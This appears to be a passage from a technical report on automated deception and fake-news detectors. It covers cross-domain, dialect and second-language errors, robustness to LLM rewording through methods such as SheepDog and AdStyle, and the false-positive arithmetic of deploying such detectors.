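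Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021), in *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection*, draw the most optimistic conclusion from this kind of training. Their detector reached 93.42% accuracy on texts including fake news, rumour tweets and spam, and they suggest that deception may follow a universal pattern. But a detector could reach that accuracy by learning a separate pattern for each domain. Evidence for a universal pattern would have to come from tests on a domain left out of training, and the larger grids show little sign of such a pattern.

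*Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares six fine-tuned models and seven general language models on seven datasets, two of them legal. The fine-tuned models' scores on legal text are evidence of transfer only if those models were trained on other kinds of text. Pfründer and colleagues' detector, which performed poorly on trial transcripts, was tested in a different setting from the one it was trained on.

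### Separating topic from source

Reviews of different products offer a cleaner test of topic, because the register and labelling method stay the same. In *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017), Yao, Dai and colleagues trained detectors on reviews from one of four categories (books, health, electronics or films) and tested them on the other three. An LSTM caught 37.5% of the deceptive reviews on average, and 63.7% of the reviews it flagged were deceptive. Cues based on advertising language improved detection whichever category was used for training. However, some of this detection may have relied on the habits of individual writers, if the same people write paid reviews in several categories.

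Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) went furthest in separating the factors, in *Yesterday's News*. They assembled 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022, and labelled each reliable or unreliable according to its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They masked publishers' references to themselves and removed duplicates so that the detector couldn't simply identify the source. Then they split the same articles in several ways, each time keeping one thing out of the training data.

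Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive than F1 to the share of each class:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of correct and incorrect passes. Guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1. The table compares results on articles of the kinds used in training with results on the held-out articles.

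| Kept out of the training data | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| COVID-19 articles | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
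| Other questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The detector did no worse on articles about COVID-19, a subject absent from its training data. It had been trained on other articles from the same publishers, which evidently wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. In other tests, new topics and new publishers each lowered its score by about 0.1. Changes in political leaning lowered it further and matter more to a moderator, because a detector trained to recognize unreliable left-leaning news may misjudge honest right-leaning articles.

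The fall from 0.56 to 0.19 probably reflects a change in the share of unreliable articles as well as the change in political leaning. On the familiar articles in that split, the detector's F1 was 0.95 for reliable articles and 0.58 for unreliable ones. Both scores are possible only if at most about 15% of those articles were unreliable. The scores on the held-out right-leaning articles fit a share nearer 60%. This estimate assumes that most of the errors were missed unreliable articles, which is how Verhoeven and colleagues explain the detector's weakness in general. A detector that has seen few unreliable articles tends to flag too few when they become common.

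Verhoeven and colleagues also froze most of the detector's DeBERTa weights and trained little more than the final layers, so a fully fine-tuned model might have higher scores and different losses.

### American and Indian writers of English

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2014), in *Cross-cultural Deception Detection*, provide natural evidence on two communities that write in English. They asked crowd workers in the United States and India for short essays on abortion, the death penalty and a best friend. Each participant wrote a truthful essay and then a deceptive one, which gave 100 essays of each kind per topic and country. A third collection, in Spanish, came from Mexico.

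They trained a support vector machine on either the words themselves or LIWC categories. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three topics, where chance is 50%. The averages were recalculated from the individual results because a few of the printed ones are off by a point.

| Features | US to US | India to US | India to India | US to India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 65.5% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
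| All LIWC categories | 68.1% | 52.5% | 63.6% | 55.1% |
| LIWC grammar and function words | 69.6% | 60.8% | 60.1% | 59.6% |

Using all the LIWC categories, the American detector scored 13 points lower on Indian essays than on American ones. An Indian detector scored only 8.5 points higher than the American one on the Indian essays, so part of the 13-point drop came from the Indian essays being harder to classify. Using only grammar and function words, the two detectors scored within half a point of each other on Indian essays. That difference is negligible, since sampling error with 600 essays per country is about 4 points either way.

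Using all the LIWC categories, the detector trained on Indian essays correctly classified only 39.2% of the American essays on the death penalty. This is worse than chance, since guessing on 200 essays would rarely score below 43%. Reversing the detector's verdicts would have been more accurate on this topic. It had probably learned some cues that point the other way in American writing.

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea also looked for the LIWC categories most typical of lies and truths in each country. They found that liars in all three countries used more negations and more references to other people, and that honest writers referred more to themselves. However, four of the five scores for honest writing ("I", "we", optimism and friends) are identical to two decimal places for the US and India. Independent sets of essays would hardly ever produce that, so someone may have copied figures from one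 part of the table to the other, which would weaken the evidence for shared cues.

The study can't isolate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea selected writers by location, without distinguishing those who grew up speaking Indian English from those who learned English later. Abortion and the death penalty have different histories in the two countries, and the same fee may have motivated writers more in one country than in the other. Any of these differences could change how people argue for a view they don't hold.

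The detectors may also have transferred between countries by recognising which essay was written second, rather than by detecting deception. Across the three countries, deceptive essays averaged 62 words and truthful ones 81. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of lying, but everyone wrote the deceptive essay second, when they may have been tired or short of things to say. LIWC features based on total counts carry information about length, so a detector could learn to recognise second essays in one country and still work in another.

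Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea conclude that their detectors aren't sensitive to topic, because those trained on two topics and tested on the third averaged 72.8% accuracy on American essays, compared with 65.5% within a topic. The detectors tested across topics also had more than twice as many training essays. But accuracy rose only on the two opinion topics, from 63.8% to 80.4% on abortion and from 58.1% to 77.2% on the death penalty. It fell from 74.5% to 60.8% on essays about a best friend. Training on one set of opinions seems to have helped with the other, while a detector trained on opinions did poorly on personal feelings.

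### Cues that reverse between communities

Evidence from psychology suggests why a detector might label one community's truthful statements deceptive and its deceptive statements truthful. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues, in which 320 people in North West England each wrote one truthful and one deceptive statement in English about an experience or an opinion. The researchers classed participants who identified as Black African or South Asian as members of more collectivist cultures, which put group goals first, and those who identified as White British or White European as members of more individualist ones.

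When they lied, individualists used fewer first-person pronouns and collectivists used more, as in the studies mentioned earlier. Lying individualists also used more third-person pronouns, while lying collectivists used fewer, perhaps because they wanted to keep their social group out of the lie. A detector that treats a lack of "I" as suspicious would therefore tend to rate honest collectivists as more deceptive than lying ones, and changing its threshold could not correct this.

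Other cues lost their value in some groups without reversing. Negation was a sign of lying only in the collectivist group. Details of place were a sign of honesty among the individualist participants and mattered less among the others. Participants in every group used more positive words when lying than when honest, which is the opposite of the pattern given in many lists of cues.

Unlike the comparison of American and Indian essays, the experiment holds country and language constant. Each group still includes people with many native languages and traditions, and the people labeled "South Asian" may have little else in common.

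Papantoniou and colleagues looked for the same effects in 11 existing English, Dutch, Russian, Spanish and Romanian datasets from six countries. They trained logistic regression and BERT models for each language and also tried a multilingual BERT across languages. They found indications that some cues have cultural origins, most clearly pronouns and the expression of emotion, and concluded that no single approach would work for all cultures and languages.

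They use countries to stand for cultures, but their datasets range from hotel reviews to transcripts of radio programmes, so a difference between two countries may be a difference between two registers, a weakness shared by other comparisons of many datasets. Grammar also affects the results, because Spanish and Romanian speakers often leave out "I" when the verb already shows who is speaking. Whatever the speaker's culture, a count of pronouns in those languages therefore measures something other than how far speakers distance themselves from what they say.

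### Honest people writing in a second language

Second-language writers may be at particular risk of false accusation because, as Velutharambath and colleagues note, their honest accounts tend to be simpler and less detailed.

A small calculation shows how such an effect could escape notice. Take a detector that uses only verifiable detail, with the *g* of 0.49 and the halfway threshold described earlier. Now suppose that writing in a second language lowers the amount of detail by a quarter of a standard deviation in lies and truths alike. That figure is invented. The results would be:

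| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Honest texts flagged | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each | 59.7% | 59.4% |

The detector would wrongly flag half of the honest second-language writers, but its accuracy would hardly change because it would also catch more of the liars. A vendor could therefore truthfully report equal accuracy for both groups while concealing the harm to honest second-language writers.

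The size of the effect remains uncertain. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea report accuracy by country, not false positive rates for second-language writers. *Linguistic cues to deception and perceived deception in interview dialogues* (2018) is more relevant because it finds that patterns of deception vary with speakers' native language. Its best classifier, which combined linguistic features with personal traits, had an F1 of 72.7 across all speakers, but its false positive rates could still be very different for native and non-native speakers. Studies of human judges, or of software that detects machine-written text, can't provide these rates because they measure other kinds of error.

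As with dialects, an auditor can use honest texts alone to measure the difference in false positive rates between first- and second-language writers, if both groups do the same task. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, the auditor would need about 680 honest writers in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Grouping the second-language writers by proficiency would also help, since the difference may be large for beginners and absent for fluent writers.

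### From human-written to machine-written fakes

In the two rewriting studies, the tests on personal stories used lies that people had invented and a language model had reworded. Research on news has also tested detectors on fakes that a model wrote. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports results for five detectors, including BERT and RoBERTa, that were trained on one news collection and tested on another, PolitiFact++. One version of each detector was trained only on human-written articles, and another on equal numbers of real and fake articles by people and by machines. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the five detectors, in percentage points.

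| Test articles | Trained on human writing | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Real, human-written | −26.8 | −27.2 |
| Fake, human-written | −16.0 | −11.4 |
| Real, machine-written | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Fake, machine-written | −8.4 | +0.7 |

Accuracy fell most on human-written articles, and more on real ones than on fakes. RoBERTa trained on human writing lost 52 points on real human-written news, so it labelled a much larger share of these articles as fake in the new collection than in the old one. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, lost only 5. Including machine-written articles in the training data removed the average loss on machine-written fakes but did not reduce the loss on real human-written news.

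The detectors may have lost less accuracy on machine-written news because a language model writes in much the same style whatever the subject, while human journalists' style varies between celebrity gossip and politics. The smaller losses don't mean that the detectors were good at judging machine-written news, since a weak detector has little accuracy to lose.

These figures measure the effect of changing collections for each kind of author, but not the effect of changing from a human author to a machine. To measure that, a tester would train a detector only on human writing and compare its results on human-written and machine-written fakes from the same collection. The test would also need honest texts by both humans and machines, since some detectors flag nearly all machine writing.

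## Making a detector depend less on wording

If rewording a text changes a detector's verdict, the developer can retrain the detector on more varied texts, choose features that rewording doesn't change, rewrite every text before scoring it, or check the text's claims instead of its style. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from news, not personal statements.

### Adding reworded texts to the training data

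The easiest remedy is augmentation, in which the developer rewords the training texts, gives each new version the label of its original and trains the detector on both the originals and the new versions. If the paraphrases swap "phone" and "smartphone" in honest and fake reviews alike, the choice of word predicts the label less well. The developer has to reword texts from both classes, because if only one is reworded, the rewording itself will become a sign of that class.

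Augmenting the training data works well when it fills a known gap. When Su, Zhuo and colleagues added ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news, their detectors largely stopped flagging such paraphrases as fake. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) also rewrites training texts with a language model, including by paraphrasing them, to weaken the shortcuts they contain.

Training on rewritten articles can also improve a detector but still leave it useless. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, fine-tuned Llama 2 with and without such articles. On three sets of news restyled to mislead it, adding the rewritten articles raised its macro F1 by about 8 points each time, to 44, 56 and 42, while random guessing would score about 50. They trained it for only one pass through the data, so longer training might have produced better results.

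A detector trained this way may still fail on kinds of variation that the new texts lack. Even training on the right kind of variation may not help. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, training on dialect texts barely changed most detectors' scores or lowered them, and Glenski and colleagues needed an ensemble to handle altered characters consistently.

### Penalising different verdicts

Consistency training adds a penalty when the detector scores two versions of a text differently:

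loss = task loss + λ × disagreement

The task loss measures how wrong the detector is on the original, and λ sets how much agreement matters. Suppose that a fake review gets a deception score of *p* and its paraphrase gets *q*. The usual task loss for a deceptive text is −ln *p*. A common measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

disagreement = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

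It is zero when the scores match. The table compares three outcomes for the review.

| Original, paraphrase | Task loss | Disagreement | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training minimizes the loss, so ideally it raises the paraphrase's score to 0.7. That requires a sign of deception that both versions share and the detector can learn. Without one, the remaining options are the first and last rows. At λ = 1, the loss is lower if the detector keeps scoring the two versions differently. At λ = 2, it is lower if the detector scores both 0.5, which is consistent but useless for detecting deception.

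The disagreement term doesn't require labels, so a developer could use pairs of reviews in AAE and SAE without knowing which are honest. This matters because labelled examples of deception in dialect are so scarce. But if the detector is wrong about one version of a review, penalising disagreement can make it wrong about the other too.

### SheepDog and restyled news

Wu, Guo and Hooi built SheepDog, the best-known detector designed to depend less on wording, after testing 13 others on restyled news. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite real articles in the style of the tabloids *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*, and fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. This pushes a detector that relies on tone towards the wrong answer on both real and fake articles. Ordinary editing should do less damage than this worst case.

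All 13 detectors lost accuracy. Zero-shot Llama 2 scored a macro F1 of 25.8 on celebrity news from GossipCop, below the 33.3 it would have scored by giving every article the same label.

To train SheepDog, GPT-3.5 writes two new versions of each article. One is "neutral" or "objective and professional", and the other is "sensational" or "emotionally triggering". The detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scores all three versions, and its loss has three equally weighted parts:

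loss = error on the original + average disagreement with the two rewrites + error on reasons

GPT-3.5 picks the reasons each fake article is fake from four possible faults, such as a lack of credible sources or biased opinion. Real articles get none. The detector learns to predict which faults apply to an article.

The table gives macro F1 on the original test articles and on the versions in the style of the *National Enquirer* and CNN. LUN is a collection of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

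| Detector | PolitiFact: original | Restyled | GossipCop: original | Restyled | LUN: original | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 82.1 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

SheepDog did better on restyled news without doing worse on the originals. Nearly all of the gain came from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog scored within a point of RoBERTa on restyled news. Removing the reasons lowered its score by less than a point, which is unsurprising because the reason labels are blank for every real article and so mostly repeat the label "fake".

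The kind of rewriting also matters. UDA, an older consistency method, makes its variants by translating a text into another language and back, which changes words but largely keeps the tone. With BERT as the base model, UDA raised the score on restyled LUN articles from 56 to 62, while a BERT version of SheepDog scored 80.

SheepDog's results can't come mainly from learning GPT-3.5's style, even though GPT-3.5 rewrote both the training and the test articles. A version trained on Llama 2's rewrites scored almost as well on PolitiFact and GossipCop, and scored 82 on LUN.

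The large gain on LUN is less certain. Wu and colleagues call SheepDog stable across different rewriting instructions, but its LUN score was about 86 when the second rewrite was always "sensational" and 77 when it was always "emotionally triggering". They attribute the gain to LUN's training and test articles coming from different publishers. Yet they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

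Some rewrites also change the content. GPT-3.5 compared neutral-toned rewrites with their originals and judged that, in 11% to 14% of cases, the central claim of one version did not follow from the other. In one published example, the original headline says police "busted" a president's daughter, but according to the article she left the party before they arrived. The rewritten headline mentions her "recent activities" instead. The detector is still trained to treat the rewrite as fake, even though one of the false claims has been removed.

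### Searching for harder rewrites

SheepDog uses four fixed tones, and an adversary can choose a fifth. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, search for whatever rewriting confuses the current detector most. Their method, AdStyle, runs for ten rounds. In each round, GPT-3.5 receives earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones. The program tries each on 30 training articles and calculates

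score = |AUC − 0.5|

A low score means the detector is close to guessing. An AUC far below 0.5 counts against an instruction, because a rewrite that reverses the detector's verdicts has probably disrupted the content. The program then picks three instructions that confuse the detector, mostly keep the meaning and differ from one another. It rewrites the whole training set with them, keeps the labels and trains the detector again. By the second round, the instructions include one for a "haunting and macabre tone".

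The table shows average AUC on news restyled after the same four publishers. Constraint is a collection of posts about COVID-19.

| Training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

AdStyle helped most when training data were scarce. Trained on a tenth of the PolitiFact articles, it had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.653 for SheepDog. It also had a higher AUC than SheepDog when a different language model, Gemini-Pro, restyled the test articles (0.912 compared with 0.890).

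Much of the benefit comes from the detector's feedback. When GPT-3.5 proposed instructions without seeing earlier scores, AUC on PolitiFact fell to 0.883. Choosing randomly among its proposals, instead of using the selection rule, gave 0.930. With about 155 test articles, an AUC in this range is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, so the selection rule may add nothing.

Park and colleagues check whether each rewriting instruction generally preserves meaning, but not whether it does so for every article. An instruction that usually preserves meaning can still distort a particular article, which stays in the training set with its old label. For example, a real story retold in a "nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated" tone may no longer be true. They also report only AUC, so a site can't tell what the false positive rate would be at the threshold it would use. *MANTIS* (2026) extends the idea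 by stress-testing individual articles and training on the worst case.

### How SheepDog copes with new rewrites

Two tests from 2026 used rewrites unlike SheepDog's own. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) kept SheepDog's training data and had GPT-4o rewrite the test articles to express joy, happiness, anger or sadness. Accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 88.8% to between 71.7% and 84.2%, depending on the emotion. It fell by 4 to 7 points on LUN and hardly at all on GossipCop. The ranking of emotions means little, because even the near-synonyms "joy" and "happiness" differed by about 4 points on PolitiFact, or four of its 90 test articles.

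The paper's own detector, which also receives background information that GPT-4o writes about each article, did slightly better than SheepDog in most of these tests. But GPT-4o wrote the background from the original article, before the emotional rewriting. A site that receives only the rewritten version couldn't produce that background, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

The other test, in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, produced a far worse result. After a language model rewrote the GossipCop articles in a neutral tone, SheepDog flagged 96% of the fake stories and 93% of the real ones as fake. The paper attributes this to the loss of emotional cues. That explanation fits badly, because the paper also finds that detectors tend to classify neutral articles as real, and SheepDog did the opposite. SheepDog had also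 been trained on neutral rewrites. The retraining or patterns introduced by the rewriting model could be the cause, so a buyer should repeat this test before accepting or rejecting SheepDog.

### Choosing features that transfer

A developer can also base the detector on features that should mean the same thing on any subject. Specific detail is a good candidate because psychological theory links it to honest accounts, and a program can identify it by grammar instead of a word list. "Forty minutes at the front desk" and "two years with the same battery" share only the word "the", but both contain an exact number and a phrase that narrows down the noun.

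Vogler and Pearl (2020), in *Using linguistically defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, tested features of this kind on hotel reviews, opinions and answers to interview questions. The features helped most when the training texts differed greatly in content from the test texts. This makes sense because a word like "chandelier", learned from hotel reviews, doesn't help a detector assess answers in a job interview.

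Features that measure how much detail a text contains should change little under a careful paraphrase, but they fail when honest people leave detail out, as those writing in a second language often do. A liar can also ask a chatbot to add detail. A grammar program built for the standard variety of a language may miss detail in dialect, so an auditor should compare its counts on pairs of texts with the same content, one in each variety.

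### Rewriting every input into one form

A developer can remove variation in style before classification instead of training the detector to handle it. AdSent, the detector proposed in the study of sentiment attacks, uses a language model to rewrite the training articles in a neutral tone, then fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on the neutral versions. It rewrites each new article the same way before classifying it.

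AdSent had a macro F1 of about 88 on neutral PolitiFact articles and 78 on neutral GossipCop articles. It scored 84 to 88 on Wu and colleagues' restyled PolitiFact articles, compared with 80 to 82 for SheepDog. But AdSent is built on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and SheepDog on the much smaller RoBERTa. The paper doesn't report results for Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the original articles, so the advantage could come from the larger model and not from the rewriting.

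These averages also obscure false positives, which harm honest publishers. AdSent wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real PolitiFact articles in their original form and 18% to 22% after they were restyled as tabloid stories. It also caught more of the restyled fakes, so its F1 score stayed high. Neutralising the tone evidently had not removed all of the tabloid style.

Placing a neutraliser in front of an existing detector is riskier still, because the detector has never trained on its output. Singh and Goyal (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, make the idea look attractive. They tested three zero-shot models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that sensational and emotional rewrites did nearly all the damage. The models became much less accurate but stayed just as confident, while neutral rewrites did little harm. The AdSent experiments found the opposite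 for zero-shot Llama 3.1, whose F1 was lowest on neutral articles. These are its results on the 90 PolitiFact test articles:

| Version | Real articles flagged (of 45) | Fakes caught (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 22 |
| Negative tone | 13 | 30 |
| Neutral tone | 5 | 16 |

Emotional rewriting mainly made the model flag real news as fake, while neutral rewriting mainly made it miss fakes. The two studies' results could differ on which is worse if their articles or models were prone to different errors. Either way, a site that rewrote every article in neutral language before giving it to this model would miss more fakes and flag more real news than if it left them unchanged.

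When Llama paraphrased personal statements in neutral language, Pfründer and colleagues' detector missed over a third of the lies. Retraining it on paraphrased statements might help it catch some of those lies, but not if the paraphrasing had removed the pronouns, hesitations or odd details that gave them away.

The rewriter can also change facts. An expert compared ten neutral rewrites of PolitiFact articles with the originals and found no altered facts, but with a sample of ten, the true rate of altered articles could still be as high as about 26%. Three of the ten negative rewrites contained altered facts, mostly because the model had changed quotations.

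Converting African American English (AAE) into Standard American English also treats a writer's grammar as a fault to correct, and puts the risk of mistranslation on people who write in AAE. If the rewriter turns "The staff be friendly" into "The staff are being friendly", it changes a claim about how the staff usually behave into one about how they are behaving now. The detector may then give consistent verdicts, but on a claim the guest didn't make. Speakers of the dialect should check the rewritten texts, and an auditor should count the rewriter's mistakes as detector errors.

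*FactGuard* (2025) goes further than changing an article's tone by using a language model to extract the topic and core content, which reduces the influence of style. The detector outperformed its baselines on GossipCop and on Weibo21, a Chinese collection, but it still has to classify that content as true or false.

### Checking claims against evidence

For news, a developer can have the system check an article's claims against evidence instead of classifying its text. The system picks out the claims, searches for relevant sources and judges whether they support or contradict each claim. It should also be able to report when it finds too little evidence. A sober article and a lurid one that make the same claim should get the same result.

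Magomere and colleagues' tests of edited claims showed that wording still matters at the search stage. New stories may also have no reliable coverage yet, and an adversary can plant false sources.

Developers should not treat a model's commentary as evidence. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o generated the background information itself, and they say it isn't independently verified. SheepDog's reasons are even less reliable. It may label an article as lacking credible sources without looking anything up, because it has learned which texts GPT-3.5 tended to describe that way.

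Evidence can't settle whether a personal statement is a lie. No archive records whether a guest found the porter rude. Where records exist, they show only whether a statement is accurate. If the hotel's system shows that a guest waited ten minutes and the review says forty, the guest may have lied or may have misjudged the time. An accurate statement can also be meant as a lie, as with Ibbieta's statement about the cemetery, which a fact-checker would rate true. An insurer can use records to decide whether a claim is payable, but it needs other grounds to accuse the customer of lying.

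### Consistency is not accuracy

A detector that always answers "truthful" catches no lies, but its flip rate, its robustness gap and the disagreement term in its loss are all zero. A developer who reports a lower flip rate after retraining should therefore also report how often the detector is right on both versions of a text. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 840 verdicts stayed the same, but 150 of those were wrong both times, so the detector was right on both versions of only 690 texts. A detector that always answered "truthful" would be right on both versions of 500.

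Training for consistency also can't add a signal that the text lacks. If rewording removes every difference between lies and truths, the gap *g* between them is zero and accuracy on equal numbers of each is 50%, however long the training lasts. The DEFABEL results suggest that some tasks are close to this case.

When some of the signal lies in wording, making a detector more consistent across wordings lowers its accuracy. For example, a detector might combine a typical word-count cue (*g* of 0.26) with verifiable detail (0.49). If the two are independent, their combined *g* is √(0.26² + 0.49²), or 0.55, which gives 60.9% accuracy. Training that removes the word-count cue reduces accuracy to 59.7%, a small loss in exchange for steadier verdicts. A detector with only the word-count cue would fall from 55.2% to 50%.

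## Deciding whether and how to deploy a detector

Even if a detector tests well, whether to use it also depends on how common deception is among the texts it will receive, what happens to a writer whose text it flags, and how anyone would find out that a flag was wrong.

### From error rates to flags

Suppose a review site receives 10,000 reviews in Standard American English and 10,000 in another dialect, and 5% of each group are deceptive. In Standard American English, the site's detector catches 80% of the deceptive reviews and flags 10% of the honest ones. In the other dialect, it catches 70% of the deceptive reviews and flags 15% of the honest ones.

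| | SAE | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews flagged | 400 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Honest reviews flagged | 950 of 9,500 | 1,425 of 9,500 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 1,775 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 20% |

Most flagged writers are honest even in the SAE group. In the dialect group, the detector flags 475 more honest writers and catches 50 fewer fakes. The size of this gap is invented, but most of the fine-tuned detectors that Lucas and colleagues tested did slightly worse on human-written dialect text.

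The balance of correct and wrong flags follows from two ratios:

correct flags / wrong flags = (deceptive texts / honest texts) × (recall / FPR)

For the SAE reviews this is (5/95) × (80/10), or 0.42 correct flags for every wrong one. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive reviews, the same detector would make eight correct flags for every wrong one, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 89% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of the site's reviews were deceptive, about 7% of the flags would be correct. Nobody knows exactly how many reviews are deceptive, so the site should repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate.

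### When one threshold fails a group

Suppose that the site removes every review its detector flags. Removing a fake brings a benefit *B*, and removing an honest review does harm *C*. The policy does more good than harm if

correct flags × B > wrong flags × C

This holds for the SAE reviews if *C* is less than 0.42 times *B*, and for the dialect reviews only if it is less than 0.25 times *B*. If *C* is a third of *B*, the policy is worthwhile for SAE reviews and harmful for dialect ones. If one review in ten is in the dialect, the combined ratio of correct to wrong flags is 0.40, so a site that checked only the average would approve the policy.

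The site could raise the threshold for the dialect group alone or for everyone. The table shows what each option would do if the detector's scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in every class and group.

| Policy | SAE recall | SAE FPR | Dialect recall | Dialect FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 80% | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| Higher threshold for dialect only | 80% | 10% | 61% | 10% |
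| Higher threshold for everyone | 72% | 6% | 61% | 10% |

A separate threshold for the dialect can equalise the false positive rates, but the detector then misses 39% of the fakes in the dialect and 20% of those in SAE. Removing both differences would require a better detector, not just a different threshold, because this one separates honest and deceptive texts less well in the dialect.

Separate thresholds also require the site to know which dialect each review is in. A program that guesses the dialect will make mistakes, and many people mix dialects or switch between them. Sellers could write their fakes in whichever dialect has the more lenient threshold. To set each threshold, the site would also need about 860 honest reviews in that dialect, enough to estimate an FPR of 10% to within 2 points. It should take legal advice before treating writers differently by dialect. Raising the threshold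 for everyone avoids most of these difficulties, but the detector would then miss 38 more of the 500 SAE fakes.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The same error rates can be tolerable in one use and indefensible in another.

| Use | What a wrong flag does | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts for review | Wastes a moderator's time and may delay a post | Moderators find more deceptive posts at the top of the list than in a random sample |
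| Filtering reviews | Silences an honest customer, who may never find out | FPR by group on reviews from confirmed guests; recall on commercial and reworded fakes |
| Screening insurance claims | Delays or denies money that the insurer owes | Outcomes of past claims, flagged and unflagged, that investigators settled without seeing the score |
| Judging a witness | May help to convict an innocent person or discredit a victim | Error rates on testimony in similar cases, where independent proof shows who lied |

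A mediocre detector is most useful for ranking. If moderators have time to read 500 of the 10,000 SAE reviews, they would find about 25 fakes by choosing at random and about 275 by reading the 500 with the highest scores, again assuming bell-shaped scores. Even with ranking, an honest dialect writer would be about 1.7 times as likely as an honest SAE writer to score above the same cut-off and have a post held up.

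An insurer should test the detector on claims as it receives them, including those typed up by agents, edited by customers with a chatbot or written in a second language. If the detector flags a claim, the insurer should ask for documents. A flag can't justify refusing the claim, because a careless or brief account isn't evidence of fraud.

No published result comes close to justifying the use of a detector on a witness. Even at the average accuracy of 74%, a juror who began undecided about whether a witness was lying would have about a one in four chance of being misled by the detector. Pfründer and colleagues' detector was less accurate than that on trial transcripts. A detector trained on such transcripts may also learn to repeat the courts' mistakes, because its training labels depend partly on their verdicts.

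For high-stakes work, Loconte and colleagues favour simple models that people can explain over opaque ones that are barely more accurate. They also suggest using software to label individual cues instead of judging whether a statement is deceptive. An investigator who learns that a claim contains no dates can ask for them, but a deception score of 0.8 doesn't identify anything specific for the claimant to address.

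### Withholding a verdict on unfamiliar text

A detector should give no verdict on a text unlike those in its test set. Its confidence score won't reliably identify such texts, since detectors have often given high confidence scores to wrong verdicts on dialect writing and altered tweets. The site using the detector therefore needs rules for withholding verdicts that don't depend on the score.

A detector can start with simple limits, such as accepting only English hotel reviews of 50 to 300 words. It can also measure how close each text's embedding is to the nearest texts in the test set, and withhold a verdict when the distance is too large. To choose the cut-off, a tester can leave one register out of the reference texts and check whether the detector withholds verdicts on texts in that register. The detector can also score each text alongside two plain paraphrases and abstain if the verdicts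 differ, though this will miss a text that it gets wrong in every version.

Staff should handle a text with no verdict the same way as an unflagged one, because treating it as suspicious would turn abstaining into another kind of flag. Abstaining can also hide a failure, since a detector that abstains on nearly every review written in dialect may still have a low error rate on the few it judges. The site should therefore report how often the detector abstains for each group.

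### Monitoring after launch

A fixed detector can become less accurate as language and topics change. In the news tests by Verhoeven and colleagues, a detector did markedly worse on articles from the same publishers in other years. Honest customers may also start using new writing software that changes the style of their reviews.

The share of texts flagged is easy to track but hard to interpret. Suppose it rises from 13.5% to 18% on the SAE reviews. The share of fakes may have risen from 5% to about 11%, or the FPR may have risen from 10% to about 15%. The site would want to keep the detector in the first case and might want to withdraw it in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the site needs to test the detector every few months on a fresh sample of reviews from confirmed guests, with results for each group.

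Missed fakes are harder to track. Of the 8,650 SAE reviews that the detector passes, only 100 are fake. A random sample of 500 would contain about six fakes, but the number could range from two to 11 by chance. The site can supplement the sample with fakes that it finds in other ways, such as through a seller's leaked instructions to reviewers.

Running the detector on a fixed set of original and reworded texts after every software update shows whether the detector itself has changed, including when a vendor replaces the language model behind it. The site should not use the detector's own flags as labels for retraining, because the new version would learn to repeat the old one's errors.

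### What human review can add

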